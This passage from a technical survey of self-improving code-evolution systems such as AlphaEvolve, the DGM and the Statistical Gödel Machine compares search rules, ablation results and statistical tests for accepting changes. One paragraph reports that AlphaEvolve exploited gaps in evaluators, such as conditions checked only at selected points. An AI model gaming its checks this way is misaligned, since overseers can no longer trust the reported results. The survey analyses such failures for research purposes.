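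Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, usually by having it evolve programs that search for a mathematical object. AlphaEvolve stores a variety of these programs, but they all try to improve on the best object found so far. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. A later program can therefore outscore an earlier one simply because it started from a better object.

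### Evaluation cascades and several scores

Like the DGM, AlphaEvolve can test programs in stages, but its stages increase in difficulty. Novikov and colleagues call this an evaluation cascade. Suppose a quick test takes one minute and the full test takes an hour. If 20 of 100 programs pass the quick test, the cascade uses about 22 hours of computing instead of 100. These savings matter because a single AlphaEvolve program can take around 100 computing hours to evaluate. However, an early stage may reject a program whose advantage would appear only on harder cases.

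AlphaEvolve users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as simplicity. The system can treat the grade as an additional score or discard programs that fall short.

AlphaEvolve can optimize several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improves results even when the user cares about only one score. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to be built differently, so showing the model a mixture of them leads to more varied proposals.

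Combining the scores into one number, as SICA does, instead sets a price at which the search may trade one quality for another. Nian and colleagues used

$$\text{score} = 0.8 \times \text{recall} + 0.2 \times \text{nDCG}$$

where recall is the share of relevant documents that appear in the first 100 results, and nDCG measures how well the first ten are ordered. A change that gains one point of recall and loses three points of nDCG raises the score by 0.2, so it can replace the occupant of its cell. Nian and colleagues saw such trades in practice: nDCG fell at the steps where recall made its largest jumps.

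Starting from BM25, a standard ranking formula, the search raised the combined score, a weighted sum of recall and nDCG, from 40.3 to 44.6 on the 12 datasets it used and from 49.8 to 52.2 on 16 held-out datasets. On the held-out datasets from one benchmark, BEIR, recall rose by 1.5 points, while nDCG, which measures ordering, fell by only 0.3. A developer who considers ordering essential would need to set a minimum for nDCG, because in a weighted sum a large enough gain in recall can offset any loss in nDCG.

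### How far this is self-modification

AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that are separate from its own code. When it improves a scheduling rule or a geometric packing, its language model, database and evaluator stay the same, and the improved program does not help to write the next one. In STOP, by contrast, the improver rewrites itself.

Some systems go part of the way. AlphaEvolve can evolve the instructions in its own prompts, which it keeps in a separate database. Assumpção and colleagues' system does this too, and gives a prompt $P$ the score of the best program written with it:

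$$f(P) = \max_{S\ \text{written with}\ P} f(S)$$

This resembles HGM's idea of judging an agent by its descendants. But a maximum can rise but never fall as the system uses a prompt more often, so an average prompt with 50 attempts may outrank a good one with two. Wang, Su and colleagues train the model itself during the search, using the results of its attempts. With an 8-billion-parameter model, their system packed 26 circles into a unit square with radii that sum to 2.63598, compared with 2.63586 for AlphaEvolve.

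AlphaEvolve has also improved the software and hardware behind Gemini, the family of models it runs on. Novikov and colleagues report four engineering projects at Google:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Result | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | Simulation on recent workloads that the search had not used |
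| Matrix-multiplication routine for training Gemini | 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% | Timing on real chips, including input sizes that the search had not used |
| Arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU, Google's AI chip | Removed unnecessary bits | Verification that the circuit still works correctly, then validation by TPU designers |
| FlashAttention, a core routine in language models, on GPUs | 32% faster, and 15% faster for the steps around it | Comparison with the original on random inputs, then confirmation by human experts for all possible inputs |

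Google deployed the first two changes and integrated the third into a chip design. Human checks were strictest for the circuit and FlashAttention, where AlphaEvolve rewrote the computation itself. In the other two projects, the engineers limited what it could change. In the training routine, AlphaEvolve changed only how large matrices are divided into blocks and left the arithmetic the same. The scheduling rule ranks only machines that Google's existing software has found suitable for a job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine unable to run it. After Google rolled out the scheduling rule, measurements across its data centres confirmed the gain.

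The scheduling rule is also short enough for an engineer to understand. If a job would use a fraction $c$ of a machine's free processing power and a fraction $m$ of its free memory, the machine's priority is

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

A machine scores −3 if the job would take half of its processing power and half of its memory. A machine scores −5.25 if the job would take 20% of its processing power and 80% of its memory, so the job goes to the first machine. The last two terms of the score penalize uneven use, which can leave a machine with plenty of one resource and none of the other. Novikov and colleagues preferred this program to a neural network partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behavior.

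These projects form a loop in which Gemini helps to train later versions of Gemini, but the loop was slow and weak in 2025. The 23% speedup saved only 1% of training time because the routine accounts for roughly 5% of the total. Ten more savings of 1% would cut training time by less than 10%. Novikov and colleagues say each turn of the loop takes months. The TPU change mattered even less, because Google's chip-design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage.

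### Exact and noisy evaluators

FunSearch found its set of 512 vectors in only four of 140 runs. The failed runs cast no doubt on the result, because a computer can check the set exactly. For any two different vectors, exactly one third vector would make the sum zero, so the computer can go through all 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third vector is never in the set. On a noisy benchmark, picking the best of 140 runs would be a warning sign, because the winner might only have been lucky.

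Unlike exact evaluators, agent benchmarks produce scores that depend partly on luck. If 100 agents each have a true success rate of 50% and are tested on 60 tasks, the highest score will be about 66% by luck alone. An exact evaluator would give all 100 the same score, so a rule that requires a strictly higher score would keep the incumbent.

Noisy scores do more harm when programs replace each other within a cell than they do in the DGM's archive. For example, an agent with a true success rate of 40% might score 50% by luck and take a cell. If an agent with a true rate of 46% then scores 46% in the same cell, the rule rejects it, even though it is better. The first agent keeps the cell until another program scores above 50%, unless the system retests it.

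A mathematical construction also differs from a benchmark result because its score is the quantity mathematicians care about, whereas an agent's score is only a sample of its performance on future work. FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. Such a rule has to work on new items, so Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the evolved rule on separate data. On problems of the size used in the search, it used 5.3% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.8% for a standard method, and its lead grew on larger problems.

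Many of AlphaEvolve's search programs make random choices, so one may beat another by luck even though the evaluator's scores for what they find are exact. In its work on matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve ran each program from several random starting points and counted how often the program reached its best result. The evaluator also rounded the numbers in each solution to whole or half numbers, to rule out methods that were only approximately correct. One of the resulting methods multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the previous best general method needed 49.

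An exact evaluator can still compute the wrong quantity. For one problem about functions that may take negative values, AlphaEvolve's evaluator had to find the largest absolute value in a list. Wang, Su and colleagues explain that it instead took the absolute value of the largest number, which gives 3 instead of 5 for the list 3 and −5. AlphaEvolve's reported improvement from 1.4581 to 1.4557 does not hold under the correct formula, and neither does the earlier record. Repeating the test would not have revealed the error, because the evaluator gives the same wrong answer every time.

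Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps in evaluators, such as checking a condition only at selected points. Writing a good evaluator can take much longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

A proof gives stronger assurance than any finite set of tests. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a space whose coordinates are the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ for a prime $p$. The evaluator could test a construction only for particular primes. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found one with

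$$\frac{p^3}{4} + \frac{7p^2}{8} - \frac{1}{8}$$

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For $p = 5$, this is 53 of the 125 points. Deep Think, another Google system, derived the formula and a proof, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. This meets a standard as strict as the Gödel machine's, but the theorem concerns a finished mathematical object, so nobody had to predict how a modified agent would behave. Even so, the method soon reached its limits in 2025: in four and five dimensions the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, and the researchers checked them by hand.

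## Whether archives beat greedy search

Even with an exact evaluator, a search has to choose which program to modify next. In the DGM's experiments, drawing parents from an archive worked better than always building on the best agent. In three 2026 studies of code evolution, however, simple methods, including greedy search, did about as well as elaborate systems or better. Both findings may be right, because the experiments used very different tasks, budgets and models.

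### The DGM with parts removed

Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with three reduced versions of itself, an approach known as ablation. The Polyglot scores come from the 50 development tasks:

| Version | Agent it modifies | Agent that writes the change | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | Drawn from the archive | The same agent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
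| Greedy | Highest scorer so far | The same agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor | Drawn from the archive | The starting agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Latest version | Most recent working agent | The same agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The latest-version result is by far the worst, but it doesn't measure the advantage of an archive over greedy acceptance. This setup accepts every change that leaves the agent able to edit code, even if the score falls, and discards the previous agent. A bad edit therefore makes the agent worse at editing in the next round, with no earlier version to return to. On Polyglot, the agent finished no better than it started.

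The greedy version is the fair comparison, because it differs from the full DGM only in how it picks parents. It scored 10.3 points lower on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot.

On Polyglot, the full system solved 19 tasks and the greedy version solved 15, a gap of 8 points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points, so this gap alone is weak evidence. The three repeats of the full system strengthen it, because their average of 40.7% and standard deviation of 2.3 points are consistent with runs that solved 19, 21 and 21 tasks, all more than the greedy version. If greedy search were equally good and equally consistent, a single greedy run would land this far from the average about 6% of the time. However, Zhang and colleagues report only one greedy score, and greedy runs may vary more, since every later change builds on the early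 ones.

The SWE-bench gap is larger, but it comes from one run of each version. The greedy score is also puzzling, because 39.7% matches no whole number of tasks out of 60 or 200. If the number of tasks was close to 200, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the full DGM probably did find a better agent. This is weaker evidence that its rule is better, because many of its later improvements built on agent 24, whose new edit tool had brought the score to 40.5%. Without this tool, another run of the full DGM might also have finished near 40%.

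The full DGM also produced a larger share of working agents, with 51.3% still able to edit code, compared with 32.5% in both the fixed-editor and latest-version runs. Zhang and colleagues did not report this share for the greedy version. More working agents give a search more chances to find a good one, but also more chances of a lucky high score. They also cost more to test. The full run cost about $22,000, while the fixed-editor and latest-version runs cost about $10,000 each, so a developer with the same budget could run either of those twice and keep the better result.

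An archive was not enough by itself. The fixed-editor version kept the archive but scored slightly below the greedy version, which had no archive but let agents edit themselves. Wang and colleagues' comparison of the DGM with the greedy SICA adds little evidence, because SICA broke down on SWE-bench and the two systems' Polyglot scores differed by one task.

### Support for diversity from CodeEvolve

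Assumpção and colleagues ran ablations of CodeEvolve, their code-evolution system, on a problem with an exact score: fit 32 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. All the runs used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model with downloadable weights. They compared three rules for keeping programs:

- a regular MAP-Elites grid
- a version of MAP-Elites with irregular cells, each containing the programs closest to one of a fixed number of centre points
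- a population of limited size that admits a new program if it beats the worst one there.

CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's published result of 2.93794 only with MAP-Elites, and irregular cells worked best. Moderate migration between islands also helped. CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve when the islands formed a ring and each exchanged programs only with its two neighbours. It fell short when every island exchanged programs with every other, and did slightly worse still when the islands exchanged none. Assumpção and colleagues explain that too much migration makes the islands too similar.

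These ablations don't include greedy search. The limited population still stores many programs, so the experiment compares one way of keeping a population with another. The differences are also tiny. CodeEvolve's best result, 2.93957, is 0.06% above AlphaEvolve's, and the researchers plot their results on a logarithmic scale that magnifies differences near the top. A method that misses the threshold may just be slower to reach it. With gpt-oss-20b, another open-weight model, the full system reached only 2.93535 at first but matched 2.93957 after 50 more rounds.

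Another ablation suggests that stored programs can give the model useful ideas even when they aren't parents. CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's result when its prompts included two or three other good programs besides the parent, but not when they included only the parent's ancestors.

In CodeEvolve's exploratory steps, which pair a randomly chosen program with a newly written prompt, weak programs were improved more often than strong ones. On three problems, 42% to 59% of edits to the weakest quarter of parents improved on the parent, compared with 0% to 3% for the strongest quarter. This is limited evidence for branching from weak programs, because a weak program is easy to improve and the result may still be far below the best. A better test of whether weak programs serve as stepping stones would count how often their descendants set a new record.

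### Simple methods with the same budget

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two methods that take little code to implement. In independent sampling, a language model writes many programs from the same prompt, and the researchers keep the best. In sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, then sees a random selection of those that ran successfully and writes another batch. The search may restart from scratch after a few batches.

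They compared these methods with existing systems in four settings, including ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve:

| Setting | Budget | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling matched or beat it on four problems, sequential sampling on six |
| Scaffolds for answering competition maths questions | 50 tested scaffolds for independent sampling, about 60 for ShinkaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve and ADAS | Independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve about equal |
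| Ten machine-learning competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | Independent sampling matched or beat it in two competitions, sequential sampling in six |
| Ten optimization problems | 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | Each simple method beat it on eight problems |

At least one simple method therefore matched or beat an evolution system in every setting. On the mathematical problems, all methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The cost of the experiments limited ShinkaEvolve to one run per problem, so repeating them could reverse some of the individual wins.

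This study casts doubt on elaborate search methods, but it is not evidence for greedy search, because neither simple method uses scores to decide what to build on. The researchers use scores only at the end, to pick the best program. Sequential sampling has a low bar for entry, like the DGM's, since any program that runs can influence the next batch.

Gideoni and colleagues found that how people set up a problem can matter more than the search method. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the study improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, where lower is better. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large.

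Hints in the prompt can also distort comparisons. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing 26 circles suggests several specific strategies, such as using circles of different sizes. The system reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description of the problem. If a new system gets the hints and its competitor doesn't, the comparison partly measures the effect of the prompt.

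A $20 budget wasn't enough for every problem. In one, the goal is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. Both simple methods found arrangements of 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found one of 402, all far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so we can't tell from this result whether its search method helped.

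### Hill Sampling

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested greedy search directly. In each round, a fixed language model writes $N$ edits of the incumbent program $x_t$. If $y$ is the highest-scoring edit and $r$ is the score, the next incumbent is

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } r(y) \ge r(x_t) \\ x_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The method keeps no other programs. It accepts ties, which lets the search move to a different program of equal quality. In the best runs, $N$ was 512, so the model had many chances to improve each incumbent:

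| Problem | Model | Hill Sampling | AlphaEvolve | Attempts to reach the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | gpt-oss-20b | 2.635983 | 2.635863 | 7,168 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | OLMo-3.1-32B | 1.1095 | 1.1584 | 1,024 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.380898 | 0.380923 | 35,840 |

The circle packing took under five hours on eight graphics processors, and Beck and colleagues describe the result as the best among published methods. Greedy search can therefore produce excellent results on some problems. But the AlphaEvolve scores come from published work rather than new runs with the same model and budget, so the table can't show that the greedy rule caused the difference.

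Beck and colleagues ran a better test by adding parts of an evolution system to Hill Sampling on the Erdős problem. They tried building on several top programs, adding randomly chosen or unusually different ones, and running 64 separate populations that merged after four steps. None gave a significant improvement, and all lowered the average result. However, the test covers only one problem and one model, with three runs per method. They chose the problem because it takes the fewest rounds of improvement, which also leaves little time for a weak program to lead to something better.

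Beck and colleagues criticize the simple methods in Gideoni and colleagues' study for not consistently beating both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and for doing worse on these three problems. This criticism is only partly fair. On sums and differences of sets, independent sampling with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.1237. That is below AlphaEvolve's score but above the 1.1095 reached by both ShinkaEvolve and Hill Sampling, a greedy search that used a weaker model.

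Information about the problem mattered too. In a separate run, Beck and colleagues switched to gpt-oss-20b and added a note that the best known set is large and spread over a wide range of numbers. Hill Sampling then reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score, up from 96%. But on circle packing, removing the expert hints and starting code did not change the best result.

### Thirty search rules on three problems

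In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough comparison. They started with greedy search and added parts of more complex systems one at a time, testing 30 search rules with four models on three mathematical problems and using more than 3.1 million model outputs.

Every rule got 1,600 attempts per run with two small Qwen models, 320 with gpt-oss-20b and 160 with gpt-oss-120b. The researchers ran each new rule five times on every combination of model and problem. They ran greedy search 30 or 100 times, so they knew how much its results varied by chance.

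The rule with the best overall record was only slightly less greedy than the original:

$$\text{parent} = \begin{cases} \text{the best program so far} & \text{with probability } 0.8 \\ \text{a random program from the full history} & \text{with probability } 0.2 \end{cases}$$

Gupta and colleagues estimated how often a rule's best result from five runs would beat that of greedy search on at least seven of the 12 combinations. The estimate was 91% for this rule and 3% for the full OpenEvolve design, with its grid and islands. But when 30 rules are tested, one is likely to look good by chance. The leading rule's p-value was 0.023 before they corrected for this and 0.678 afterwards, so they found no reliable winner.

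Their results do not show that all archives are useless. The leading rule needs an archive because it sometimes draws from the full history, but it builds on the best program at least 80% of the time. In the earlier example of a new best agent among 40 weaker ones, the DGM would pick the best agent only 17% of the time. Storing old programs takes almost no resources, so resource use depends mainly on how often the system builds on them.

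Another group of rules judged programs by their descendants, as HGM does. They picked the program $x$ with the highest value of

$$\max_{d \in D(x)} S(d) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N_p+1)}{1+N_x}}$$

where $D(x)$ contains $x$ and all its descendants, $S$ is the score, $N_x$ is how often the search has modified $x$, $N_p$ is the same count for the parent of $x$, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus for neglected programs. These rules gave some of the largest gains on single combinations, especially on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Further additions often reversed the gains.

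Gupta and colleagues also compared ways of spending the budget of five full runs. A mixed group used five randomly chosen rules once each. Another method started 12 searches with different rules and stopped the weakest after each quarter of a run, leaving five, then two, then one. These are average scores over the four models, as a percentage of a reference value:

| Problem | Greedy search, five runs | One random rule, five runs | Five random rules, one run each | Twelve searches, reduced to one |
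|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | 92.1% | 89.7% | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| Heilbronn triangles | 65.4% | 62.7% | 66.5% | 69.1% |
| Autocorrelation inequality | 95.6% | 95.1% | 95.6% | 95.6% |

Greedy search was a better choice than committing to a random alternative on all three problems. The mixed group beat greedy search only on the Heilbronn problem, with three of the four models. Stopping weak searches gave the best overall average, 85.75% compared with 84.35% for greedy search. This worked because halfway scores predicted final scores well, with a rank correlation above 0.70 in 11 of the 12 combinations. After a tenth of a run, the correlations were between 0 and 0.47, so stopping searches that early would discard many good ones.

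Beck and colleagues object that none of these searches matched AlphaEvolve's scores and that choosing among many rules is itself complex. The first objection is about how far the searches got with 160 to 1,600 attempts, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between rules, which is better controlled than the Hill Sampling study's.

### Why the results differ

Differences in budget may explain some of these results, but not all. Exploring takes attempts away from the best program, which may have hurt OpenEvolve in Gupta and colleagues' tests, where four islands shared at most 1,600 attempts. But the DGM made only 80 new agents, fewer than the number of attempts in any of those tests, and still seemed to benefit from its archive. CodeEvolve also did well with ten islands and only about 750 tested programs per run.

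Noise is a better explanation, because the mathematical problems have exact scores while the DGM relies on noisy benchmarks. Greedy search can get stuck on an agent with a lucky score and reject better agents, which the DGM can still build on. Some of the archive's advantage may therefore come from tolerating inaccurate scores, and more accurate ones could help greedy search do as well.

**Local bests** matter more on some problems than others. In circle packing, moving a circle mainly affects its neighbours, so a search can often improve one part at a time. In the Heilbronn problem, each point belongs to many triangles, and moving it to enlarge one triangle can shrink another. This is consistent with varied search rules doing better on that problem, although three problems are too few to confirm the pattern.

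A language model can also escape a local best by making a large change. In Assumpção and colleagues' experiments, between 86% and 94% of edits covered more than 80% of the parent program's editable code. Greedy search with edits this large is very different from a robot inching towards the exit of a maze. The DGM prompts for one improvement to an existing agent at a time, so it may have a greater need for intermediate versions that score badly.

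**Model strength** had a much larger effect than the search rule in some tests. On the Heilbronn problem, greedy search averaged 24.5% with the smallest Qwen model and 91.3% with gpt-oss-20b. A strong model can also hide differences between search rules. On circle packing, gpt-oss-20b averaged 98.6% with greedy search, which left little room for another rule to do better. None of these studies used a model close to the best available in late 2026. A better model could make good jumps without an archive, or it could make better use of the ideas in one.

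**Self-modification** is the last difference, and the most important for this kind of agent. In Hill Sampling, a bad program is only a bad starting point, because the model that edits it stays the same. In the DGM, the agent edits itself, so a change could earn it the top score but damage its ability to make further changes. Greedy search would keep using that agent to make changes and would get stuck if all its children failed, while a search with an archive could use other agents instead.

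Zhang and colleagues' ablations don't include greedy search with the starting agent making every edit, which would test this explanation. If archives help mainly because agents edit themselves, this version should do about as well as the archive with a fixed editor, which scored 39.0% and 28.0%. If it does much worse, noise or local bests must explain more of the archive's advantage. Repeated runs would be affordable on Polyglot, where it costs about $400 to test 80 agents on 60 tasks each, plus the cost of writing the changes.

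## Measurement noise and statistical tests for acceptance

Besides keeping an archive, an agent can cope with lucky scores by requiring stronger evidence before it accepts a change. An agent that accepts changes greedily requires so little evidence that it keeps many changes that do nothing.

Suppose a candidate and the incumbent are equally good, and their results differ on ten tasks. Each of these tasks is like a coin toss, and the candidate comes out ahead if it wins at least six. The probability of this is

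$$P(\text{at least 6 of 10}) = \frac{210+120+45+10+1}{1024} \approx 0.38$$

If an agent proposes 20 changes that neither help nor hurt, and runs both versions afresh each time, it will accept seven or eight of them on average. A larger development set makes it harder for a clearly worse candidate to win, but it doesn't prevent these acceptances. When the two versions get different results on 100 tasks, an equally good candidate comes out ahead 46% of the time, because exact ties are rarer than with fewer tasks.

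Many loops test each version once and store its score. This reduces false acceptances, because every lucky score raises the score that later candidates must beat, but it also blocks real improvements. For example, if an agent that solves half of all tasks is followed by 20 equally good candidates, each tested once on 60 tasks, greedy acceptance keeps only about two of them, but the best stored score typically reaches about 37 out of 60. A better candidate, with a true success rate of 55%, then has only about a 12% chance of solving the 38 tasks needed to replace the stored version. If the loop retested both versions, the better candidate would score higher about 68% of the time.

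### PACE: a betting test for each change

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares greedy acceptance to p-hacking, in which a researcher runs many tests on the same data and keeps whichever results look good. PACE replaces the comparison of scores with a statistical test. It runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same problems, so neither gets an easier set, and counts only the problems that exactly one of them solves.

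On the remaining problems, PACE places imaginary bets that the candidate will win. It starts with a wealth of $E = 1$ and stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of its current wealth each time:

$$E \leftarrow \begin{cases} E(1+\lambda) & \text{if only the candidate solves the problem} \\ E(1-\lambda) & \text{if only the incumbent solves it} \end{cases}$$

PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chance of a false acceptance that the developer will tolerate. If the problems run out first, it rejects the candidate.

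ZayxShawn uses $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the threshold is 20. Eight straight wins are enough to pass it, since seven bring the wealth to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6. A candidate that loses once early needs ten wins.

An ordinary significance test assumes that the researcher fixes the number of observations in advance. Someone who checks after every problem and stops when the result looks good has many more chances to be fooled. The betting test allows such checks. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so no way of choosing when to stop can raise the average wealth above 1. If the wealth reached 20 with a probability of more than 1/20, stopping at that point would give an average above 20 × 1/20 = 1, which is impossible. In general,

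$$P\big(E \text{ ever reaches } 1/\alpha\big) \le \alpha$$

This is Ville's inequality, and statisticians call a test with this property anytime-valid.

The test is poor at detecting small gains. The wealth can reach 20 only if the candidate is at least eight wins ahead at some point. If each problem counts once, that is a lead of 20 percentage points on a development set of 40 problems, the size ZayxShawn used, and 13 points on the 60 tasks that the DGM used for most of its agents. The DGM's whole SWE-bench run gained only 30 points. A longer test doesn't always help. One loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so the wealth tends to shrink if the candidate wins fewer than 63% of the disagreements. Smaller bets are better for detecting smaller gains but need more problems.

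### PACE with and without a real gain to find

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. The models solved school mathematics problems, and a separate language model proposed one edit to their instructions each round. ZayxShawn then checked each accepted edit on 120 other problems and counted it as false if accuracy on them did not rise.

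In the first experiment, the instructions included a line that badly hurt accuracy, so removing it was a large improvement. These are averages over five runs:

| Model | Rule | Edits accepted per run | False | Harmful | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 points |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 points |
| 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 points |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 points |

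In every run, PACE accepted only the one real improvement. With the 3B model, the standard deviation was 30 points for the greedy results and 4 for PACE, because harmful edits caused large drops in some greedy runs. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop comparisons early.

In the second experiment, no large gain was available, and the models' answers varied randomly from run to run. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The largest lost none, even though all of its accepted edits were false, so most of those edits must have been harmless. PACE accepted two edits in nine runs, both false.

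These results show how badly greedy acceptance can perform on a small, noisy test set, but they are an easy test for PACE because a gain of 57 points or more is hard to miss. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems detected it just as reliably. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, whose removal was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average. Greedy acceptance gained all 18, although 17% of the edits it kept were false. The experiments also cover only prompt edits, with five runs per model in the first experiment and three in the second.

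PACE's guarantee applies to each decision separately, so at $\alpha = 0.05$, 100 useless candidates can still produce five false acceptances on average, and at least one is almost certain.

### An error budget for the whole run

Wu and colleagues set a limit $\delta$ on the probability of even one false acceptance in an entire run. Their Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), which they published in 2025 and revised in September 2026, divides this budget among its tests. The $k$-th test gets the allowance

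$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$, the first $K$ allowances add up to $\delta\big(1-\frac{1}{K+1}\big)$. The total therefore never exceeds $\delta$, however long the run lasts. Every test uses up its allowance, including those that end in rejection. With $\delta = 0.05$ and PACE's bet of 0.5, the standard rises like this:

| Test | Allowance | Wealth needed | Straight wins needed |
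|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 40 | 10 |
| 2nd | 0.0083 | 120 | 12 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 202,000 | 31 |

The proof that this works is short. Let $H_k$ mean that the $k$-th candidate is no better than the incumbent, and $A_k$ that SGM accepts it. If each test keeps its own error rate within its allowance, given everything that happened before, then

$$P\Big(\bigcup_k (H_k \cap A_k)\Big) \le \sum_k P(H_k \cap A_k) \le \sum_k \alpha_k \le \delta$$

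The first step uses the fact that the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their individual chances. This is true even when the events influence each other, so the agent may base new proposals on earlier decisions. With $\delta = 0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is a real improvement, as long as the agent can't alter the test and the measure of performance stays the same.

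A system that rejects everything also meets this guarantee, so Wu and colleagues calculate how much evidence a good change needs. If a candidate's true gain is $\mu$, their simplest test accepts it with probability at least $1-\beta$ when the number of tasks satisfies

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

By this calculation, an 80% chance of accepting a gain of five percentage points requires about 8,100 tasks on the first test and 13,100 on the tenth. At the DGM's price of $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks, running one candidate on 8,100 tasks would cost about $47,000.

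The formula is conservative because it allows for two versions that disagree on every task. If they disagree on only 15% of tasks, a paired test that counts wins and losses needs roughly 500 tasks for the first comparison, the number in SWE-bench Verified, and 1,000 for the tenth.

### When the budget helped and when it hurt

Wu and colleagues tried the rule in simulations where they knew each change's true effect. In one, a program estimated integrals, and each change altered how finely it divided the range of a function. Performance was the share of 36 functions that the program integrated accurately enough. The researchers ran each acceptance rule 2,000 times, with 40 proposals per run:

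| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final performance | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if ahead on eight sampled tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Also require a test at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Also require a test within SGM's budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

SGM removed the false acceptances but used 8.9 times as many evaluations. The 5% test did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations, so the benefit came from testing candidates more thoroughly rather than from the lifelong budget. The quick check alone raised performance from 47.2% to 75.8%, even though most of its runs accepted a harmful change. When the researchers required more accurate integrals, the quick check made no false acceptances, and SGM used more than three times as many evaluations to reach the same result.

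A second set of simulations mixed helpful, useless and harmful changes. In all four settings, SGM ended with lower utility than the 5% test. These two settings differ in the size of the largest gains on offer:

| Largest gain | Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Helpful changes accepted per run | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% test | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.303 |
| 0.25 | SGM | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.254 |
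| 0.10 | 5% test | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.121 |
| 0.10 | SGM | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.031 |

When gains were small, SGM lost about three quarters of the improvement. Its main benefit was avoiding changes that had no effect, since the 5% test already accepted a harmful change in at most one of 2,000 runs. That benefit isn't worth the lost improvement unless useless changes cause some other problem, such as making the code harder to maintain. The budget makes more sense where a single harmful change could do lasting damage.

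For a gain of 0.10, the test in these simulations accepts 28.7% of candidates at the 5% level but 4.6% with the tenth allowance. A better test would recover only part of this loss. Wu and colleagues calculate that no test with the same allowance and limit of 512 observations could accept more than 14.6%.

They also applied SGM to a real training loop for an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories. Each candidate had trained for longer than the incumbent, often at a different learning rate (the size of each training step). In the first test, on 25,000 randomly drawn images, only the candidate was right on 3,941 images and only the incumbent on 954. SGM accepted the candidate, and accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate, which continued from the accepted model, looked 0.4 points better on the development images. But in its test,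 only the candidate was right on 401 images and only the incumbent on 405, so SGM rejected the candidate. The run shows that the procedure works in practice, but a plain 5% test would have led to the same two decisions.

### Reusing the same test set

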